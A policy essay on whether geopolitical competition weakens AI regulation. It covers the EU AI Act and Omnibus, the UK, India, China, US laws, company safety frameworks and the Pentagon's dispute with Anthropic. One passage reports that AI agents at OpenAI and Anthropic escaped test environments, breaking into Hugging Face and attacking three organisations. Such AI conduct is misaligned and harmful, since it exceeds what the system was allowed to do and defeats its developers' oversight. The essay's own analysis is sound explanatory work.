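A binding cap, by contrast, could freeze the gap that the controls helped to create. In the two-state example, a state offered half of AI's benefits keeps the agreement if it puts the risk of catastrophe above 17%. China has about 12% of the combined computing power of the United States and China. If it received the same share of the benefits, it would keep the agreement only if it put the risk above 29%. An American offer to ease the controls would lower that threshold by giving China a larger share.

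The export controls can therefore help produce an agreement only if the United States is willing to give some of them up, and it has not publicly offered to do so in exchange for limits on AI. Such an offer will also become less valuable as China's own chips improve.

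## Domestic AI laws under competitive pressure

The limits that governments put on their own AI companies are evidence of which treaties they might accept. A state rarely accepts treaty obligations that it has refused to put into domestic law, partly because it needs domestic law and a regulator to carry out most treaties. The EU could ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention with little trouble because it already had an AI law.

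A government that rejects a domestic law because it would restrain only its own companies might still want a treaty that restrained companies in other countries too.

A large market's laws can also have some of the same effects as a treaty. An American company that sells in the EU must follow EU rules there, and it may follow them everywhere if offering two versions of its product costs more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. The opposite prediction is a "race to the bottom", in which governments weaken their rules because they fear losing business, or a technological lead, to countries with weaker ones.

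### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. It applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and it sorts uses of AI by risk:

- It bans a few practices outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases.
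- It allows high-risk uses under conditions. Some are listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or marking exams. Others are safety parts of products that already need outside inspection, such as medical devices and lifts. The supplier must manage the risks, check the training data, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee the system.
- It requires openness from some other systems. A chatbot must let people know that they are talking to a machine, and AI-generated images must carry a mark that software can detect.
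- It asks almost nothing of the rest, such as spam filters.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers must document these models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for openly released models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which would take about 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips nearly five months at 40% of full speed.

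This compute threshold is a rough guide to danger. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a third of that amount, so an efficient developer can stay below the threshold. The Commission may still designate a model below it as a systemic risk. The Act does not cap how powerful a model may be.

The EU's AI Act also does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does not apply to software an army buys to pick out vehicles in drone footage, but it does apply if a police force later buys the same software for ordinary policing. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, which is enough to explain the exclusion without AI rivalry. But the exclusion means that the most detailed AI law among the five powers does not restrict military competition.

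Developers of general-purpose models have had these duties since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine them for noncompliance. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

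### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final version took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. The law firm Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls this "the very last minute". The table compares the original Act with the amended one, using the text of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

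| | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | The Act's high-risk duties apply directly | Similar requirements to move into machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | The same, but 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
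| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Banned practices | Eight | Ten, with the new bans applying from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | From August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm | Supervises systems that a company builds on its own model | Also supervises systems from sister companies, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines |

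The two new bans cover AI that makes realistic sexual images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary because the EU added bans and rolled back nothing already in force. The claim about rollbacks isn't quite right, since the duty on staff knowledge had applied since February 2025 and is now weaker.

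The delay will also have effects after it ends. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The original Act had the same exemption, but the later date extends it to another 16 months of products. If a software company first sells a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027, for example, it could keep selling new copies to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Data protection and equality law would still protect applicants, but the employer would have no duty under the Act to monitor the tool for errors. High-risk systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

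### Why the EU delayed its rules

The official explanation is mostly that preparations ran late. The Act requires companies to make high-risk systems suitably accurate and secure, and technical standards are supposed to explain how to measure that. European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 for writing them. Several governments were also late in setting up the authorities to enforce the rules. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union says that these delays made compliance costlier than expected.

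The missing standards are a good reason for some of the delay, but not all of it. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that, under the Commission's proposal, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready. December 2027 and August 2028 were the latest possible dates. Parliament and the member states then made them the fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty, but the duties will now wait until those dates even if the standards are ready sooner. Missing standards also don't explain why the EU softened the duty on staff knowledge.

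The other stated reason is competitiveness. The preamble mentions it in a promise to cut overlapping paperwork for companies that must obey both the Act and older product laws, but doesn't name a rival. The Commission had been more direct in an April 2025 action plan, which Abiri cites for its aim of making the EU a global leader in AI.

The timing suggests that industry lobbying mattered, although the preamble does not mention it. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules. The companies had also wanted a pause for general-purpose models, but the duties for those models began on schedule in August 2025.

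The United States was pressing the EU over its digital rules in the same months. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations hurt American companies, and in November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. Most of this pressure concerned laws on online platforms, and it does not seem to have decided the content of the Omnibus. Easing the duties on general-purpose models would have been the obvious concession, since most of the leading developers are American, but the EU left those duties alone and gave the AI Office more power over American platforms. One of the clearest exemptions went to machinery, which is among Germany's largest industries.

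Late standards therefore explain why the EU had to act before August 2026, and pressure from European manufacturers probably explains much of what it did. American threats may have made officials more eager to be seen simplifying the rules. Fear of losing a race to build the best model is a poor explanation, because the EU kept the rules that affect such models most directly.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

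The Commission has also begun to use its new powers. In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude carried out cyberattacks on three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

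The Commission is probably not simply retreating, since it chose two of the best-known American AI companies for its first case during a trade dispute with Washington. But it has so far confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies, and it could settle for binding commitments from them, which the Act allows.

The legal basis is also uncertain. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers contest whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and both break-outs happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Act does not cover them, a developer would have to report a serious incident with a model it sells in the EU, but might have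 no obligation to the Commission when a more powerful unreleased model broke into a European hospital's network. Other laws, such as those on computer crime, might still apply.

If the Commission wins, a European safety rule will apply to what American companies do inside their laboratories, which no treaty does. Otherwise, the riskiest part of development will fall outside the strictest rules those companies face in Europe.

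### The UK's missing bill

The UK has no law written for frontier AI, although Labour promised one before it won the 2024 election. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that July, had said that Labour would turn voluntary codes into law and make frontier laboratories release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reports that the new government then pulled the bill from its first legislative programme at the last minute, for undisclosed reasons. Ministers next planned a short bill for that autumn, which Computing's *IT Essentials* says would have required developers to share their frontier models with the government's AI institute. By April 2025 they had put it off until the summer, and they still had not introduced it in December 2026.

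In February 2025 The Guardian reported that UK ministers were delaying the bill to align themselves with the Trump administration. That month, three days after declining to sign the Paris summit statement, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work and concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The new name suited Washington, but the institute still works on the most serious risks. It now has more than 100 technical specialists and tests leading models before their release.

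That access is voluntary, and the risk of losing it has become the government's main argument against a law. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing before release. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, reports that Reynolds feared the UK would lose access to frontier models. He said that much of the race was between the United States and China, and that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

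Reynolds was worried about the UK's suppliers, not that the UK would fall behind in a race to build models. Competition between two countries can therefore weaken the rules of a third that depends on one of them.

The worry has some basis. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in October that the government had been working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to models before release, which confirmed that the UK could lose this access (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). But losing early access for government scientists is different from losing the products. According to a Reuters report that Abiri cites, OpenAI's chief executive warned in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming rules. The EU adopted the rules, and OpenAI still sells there. The UK is a smaller market, so companies might be more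 willing to leave, but they would still give up a rich country's customers to avoid a test that some of them already take voluntarily. The Labour MP Liam Byrne similarly replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

The UK currently regulates AI companies through general laws on matters such as data protection, product safety and competition. In September a government spokesperson said that ministers "should not assume" these laws would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Howse (2026) reported that month in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

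Some new rules may arrive through a cybersecurity bill. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), who is more critical, says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith is right, ministers sought power over foreign developers less than two months before Reynolds said that such regulation might drive them away. Ministers may see investigating an incident as different from requiring tests in advance, but a company deciding whether to offer its model in Britain might treat the two alike.

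### India's guidelines

India published its non-binding AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They advise against a separate AI law for now and say that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over cautionary restraint. They also recommend a national database of AI incidents, a coordinating group of ministries and voluntary measures by companies.

India had earlier taken a stricter approach. In March 2024 its technology ministry told large platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public. In response to protests from Indian start-ups, the ministry replaced the instruction within two weeks with one that asked for warning labels. The government did not claim that China would benefit from the original rule.

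India has since tightened the law in one area, deepfakes, which have affected both Indian voters and film stars. Rules that took effect in February 2026 require platforms to label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, and give them three hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful material after an order. India's general law on data protection and online content also applies to AI companies. No Indian rule limits how a company develops a frontier model, and few companies in India could build one.

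### China's binding rules

China regulated generative AI before the EU did. Its interim measures have applied since August 2023 to services that produce text, images or other content for the Chinese public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By March 2025 regulators had registered 346 services. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

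The main purpose of the measures is political control. They forbid content that undermines state power and require services to uphold "core socialist values". They focus less on models that could help someone make a virus or could escape their developer's control, though Chinese technical standards have begun to cover these dangers. A company can also build a powerful model for its own use without registering it, because the measures cover only services offered to the public.

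China has also weakened rules to help its industry. The April 2023 draft of its generative AI measures required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final version, three months later, asked providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, exempted research and internal use, and added several articles on promoting innovation. The text does not mention foreign competitors, but at least some of the changes were probably meant to help Chinese companies catch up after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

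China has moved slowly on a general AI law. The government included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use, according to the news site ifeng. Standards for development would go beyond the 2023 measures, but the agency has only announced a plan, and companies have no new legal obligations yet.

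Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones even though a company needs government approval to launch a public chatbot in China but not in the United States. This counts against some Americans' argument that regulation would hand China the lead. Censorship rules slow a developer less than a ban on training would, but most of the rules that American companies have opposed are not bans on training either.

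### The United States: fewer federal rules, more bills

The United States is the only one of the five to have repealed a major binding rule on frontier AI. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he signed a new order intended to remove barriers to American AI leadership.

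In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China, as Abiri recounts. OpenAI told the government that year that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The House of Representatives passed the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Senators of both parties wanted to protect state laws on matters such as children's safety and musicians' voices.

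As a result, the states can still regulate. Since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Most of the leading laboratories are based there, so the state law has some of the effect of a federal one. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, saying that the country was in a race with its adversaries.

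Three major federal proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, as Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
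- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The EU does not require this.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Each bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

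Trump's position is hard to pin down. In September 2026 he dismissed fears for human survival. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The remark about China is the most useful for predicting what he might accept, because it makes his objection depend on what a rival does. A limit that bound China equally would meet that objection, but he would still reject it if he opposes robust regulation whatever China does.

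### Is there a race to the bottom?

In a race to the bottom, a government weakens its rules because other countries have weaker ones or might gain if its own were stricter. The table compares the rules that bound AI companies at the end of 2023 with those that bind them now.

| | End of 2023 | December 2026 | Did officials cite a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal duty to report the largest training runs | No such duty; a California law on safety plans and incidents | Yes, China |
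| UK | General law only | General law only; amendments to a cyber bill pending | Yes, US–China competition |
| EU | AI Act agreed but not yet law | Model rules enforceable; most high-risk rules delayed to 2027 and 2028 | Competitiveness, but no country named in the Omnibus |
| China | Registration of public generative AI services | The same, with labelling; more legislation planned | Not in the 2023 measures |
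| India | General law only | Labelling and faster removal of AI-generated media; voluntary guidelines | Not in the main decisions |

Competition has not consistently weakened domestic AI laws. AI companies face more binding rules in the EU, China and India than they did three years ago. In the United States, the federal government removed an important legal duty on AI companies, while California added one. Little has changed in the UK.

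This comparison favours governments, however, because most of them had few rules to weaken in 2023. The results are worse when compared with what governments had promised, since the UK has not introduced its bill and the EU's high-risk duties are late. Scholars of environmental law call it regulatory chill when governments postpone rules or leave them unwritten for fear of losing out to competitors. It is harder to prove than repeal, because nobody can know which laws governments would have passed without competition. Reynolds's remarks are strong evidence of it in the UK. In the EU, late standards would probably have forced some delay even without concerns about competitiveness.

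The new rules also tend not to address the race to build more capable AI. India's rules cover deepfakes, China's mostly cover content, and the EU's delayed duties cover uses such as hiring. Only the EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's law apply specifically to the development of the most capable systems, and neither limits how capable those systems may become. Competition may have had its largest effect by keeping most governments from considering limits on capability, the strictest kind, until the American bills of 2026.

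Reynolds's claim that no country could pass a frontier AI law alone is the most revealing argument about treaties. The EU has come close to disproving it, but the EU has 27 countries and a market of 450 million people. If British ministers believe the claim, they have a strong reason to seek an international agreement, and there are small signs that they might. The UK signed the Paris declaration on frontier AI in November, and Narayan has promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help verify claims about how companies develop AI. The United States would first need an authority able to carry out such an agreement. It has no federal regulator for frontier AI, though all three proposals in Congress would create one.

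## Company safety commitments and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Because the United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI, most of the limits on its leading developers are promises the developers made themselves. The companies have rewritten these promises several times and sometimes explained why, so the revisions are a good test of whether competition weakens safety commitments. Anthropic also tried to limit how the US military could use its models, and the Pentagon punished the company for it.

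### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, where governments issued their own declarations, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. A company that could not keep the risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). Governments have signed nothing this strict about frontier AI. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

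Twelve of the 20 companies have published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists another six that had published nothing by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

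The six are all three Chinese signatories and a French, an American and an Emirati company. An American executive could cite the Chinese companies as a reason not to trust Chinese promises, but half of the six are not Chinese, and 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024. The developers under the most competitive pressure, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had all published frameworks. However, publishing a framework is easy, and METR's list does not measure whether companies follow them.

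### How three frameworks changed

| | First version | Later changes | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 2023: pause training if safeguards are not ready | 2026: no unconditional promise to pause; regular risk reports with outside review | 2024 version: might lower its required safeguards |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2023: no release of a model whose risk stays "high" after safeguards | 2025: no release of a highly capable model until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk | 2025 version: may "adjust" its requirements |
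| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 2024: thresholds for dangerous abilities, with planned responses | 2025: more detail on security, deception and manipulation | 2025 version: may not adopt the measures unless others do |

In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development for models that reach a higher level, called "Critical". According to Fortune (2025), the company stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would handle that risk through its usage policies and monitoring.

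All three companies have at some point reserved the right to do less on safety if other developers do less. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

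Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a narrower exception. It allowed a substantial loosening of its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024 the exception covered any developer, including a commercial competitor, that was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

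There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. Suppose OpenAI has a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and it uses filters to block such requests. A competitor then releases an equally capable model with no filters. The amateur will use the competitor's model, so OpenAI's filters prevent less harm but still annoy biologists by blocking their harmless questions.

If every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions slow this process but may not stop it. If "more protective" means more protective than the competitor's safeguards, OpenAI could keep weakening its safeguards whenever a careless competitor did, as long as its own remained slightly stronger.

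### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy set safety levels for increasingly dangerous models. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

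Firstpost reported that Anthropic had told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

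The new policy replaces the pause with promises about openness. Anthropic now publishes a plan for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside experts review some of these reports. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

The policy also has an appendix on competitors. According to Time, Anthropic promised to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the first condition may already be nearly met. But Anthropic decides what counts as being ahead, and a company in a close race could easily decide that it was not far enough ahead.

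Critics said Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that some outsiders now considered companies' safety commitments worthless. Anthropic had always been free to amend its Responsible Scaling Policy, so in a narrow sense it broke no rule. But in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one contributor recalled more than a dozen times when employees had said the policy bound the company. Another conceded that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression.

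Among the five powers, this is the clearest case of competition weakening an existing safety commitment, because the company itself gave competition as a reason. The explanation may be partly self-serving, since blaming competitors sounds better than admitting that a pause would cost too much. Even so, a pause would be expensive largely because customers could move to a competitor.

Anthropic's new policy took effect on the day the company announced it. The company did not have to give the months of notice that a state must give when leaving an arms treaty.

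### Testing time and late reports

Companies can also formally keep a safety commitment but spend less time on it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model for dangers. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. People involved in the tests blamed the shorter testing time on pressure to release models quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes reports that safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4.

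OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could account for some of the reduction, because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. The explanation is weaker for dangers that people find only by experimenting. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Safety reports have also come late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had described the March release as experimental, and the commitments set no deadline for reports on individual models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

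Some of these promises have since become law. California's 2026 rules require large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and to follow their own safety frameworks. The companies may still weaken a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet its duties under the EU's AI Act, and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Competition can still lead OpenAI to weaken those additional practices, but it would break the law if it abandoned its duties under the Act.

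### Rival companies and rival states

Anthropic and OpenAI changed their frameworks with competition from other developers in mind. The strongest developers are American, so Congress could bind all of them without China's agreement. If three American companies each had to test a new model for three months before releasing it, none would fall behind the other two by waiting.

All three could still lose ground to Chinese companies, which makes this a matter of rivalry between states as well. How much the loss would matter depends on the size of the American lead. A three-month delay would leave the United States ahead if Chinese models were nine months behind, but not if they were two months behind, unless the delay also slowed Chinese companies that learn from American models.

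OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) treats commercial competition as a source of progress and choice that keeps power from becoming concentrated, and national competition as a matter of security. Companies that cite China when they lobby against rules blur this distinction.

Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to delay their products risk prosecution for acting as a cartel. Chief executives who wanted to slow down together might therefore need the government's permission.

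### Companies ask for common limits

In 2026 several of the companies that had loosened their promises began asking governments for limits on everyone. In June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company said its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

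On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a test environment, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said in a statement, reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

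Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He wrote that companies had to slow the improvement of their models now, because AI was speeding up its own development and because a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could cause enormous damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Banks sometimes have government supervisors in their offices in the same way.
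2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second concerns rival companies and the third concerns rival states, so Anthropic could start without a deal with China.

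The White House preferred another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

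Two more detailed proposals appeared on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Under the law, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

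OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The suggested measure came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for industry-wide limits a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

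That measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would be a score that companies could go below only with approved safeguards.

Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a company could keep its score above the limit while making the model more capable through later training on tasks such as writing software. Kaplan raised this problem on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also thought the measure was easy to manipulate, but he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. The two competitors were now publicly discussing how to measure a shared limit.

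### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests, for example by making them too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of it in October 2025 and repeated the charge against Amodei's November proposals, according to Axios. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

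In October 2026, Sacks objected more specifically to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and he warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His concern about the threshold is reasonable, because a training run of that size takes about seven million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost roughly $18 million at $2.50 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that today, and many more will be able to as chips improve. If the bill required expensive audits, Anthropic could afford them far more easily than a company with 30 employees.

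The charge is less convincing for the limits on speed. A 60-day wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one would mainly slow companies that already have the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give start-ups time to catch up. A company that wanted to keep competitors out would have no good reason to ask for such a rule, unless it expected Congress to reject it.

Companies that want common rules reply that none of them can slow down alone without falling behind. This argument has become more credible since February, when Anthropic gave up a burdensome promise for that reason. It is also convenient, because it lets a company continue without slowing down while it waits for a law that may never pass.

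Since 2023, AI companies have seemed willing to act alone in being more open than their competitors and sometimes in delaying a product. They have been much less willing to promise on their own to stop development. Anthropic, for example, let in outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors and limited the release of its Mythos model. Both steps had downsides for the company, but neither required it to stop training stronger models.

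A common rule is more likely than it was a year ago. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI law. Trump could still veto a bill. If a serious one advances, the companies' lobbying over its details will be better evidence of their intentions than their essays.

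### The limits Anthropic wanted to keep

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion.

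In January 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic published its policy without the promise to pause, and gave him three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused and kept its limits on military use, despite serious consequences. The published policy covered how Anthropic builds its models, whereas the contract covered what a customer may do with them.

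Amodei said in February that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, but he did not demand a ban and accepted that such weapons might one day be essential to national defence. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which could assemble a detailed picture of anyone's life from data the government can legally buy.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

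The designation went further than ending a contract, because it also kept other contractors from building Claude into the systems they supply to the Pentagon. Few people would dispute that the Pentagon, like any customer, may stop buying a product whose terms it dislikes.

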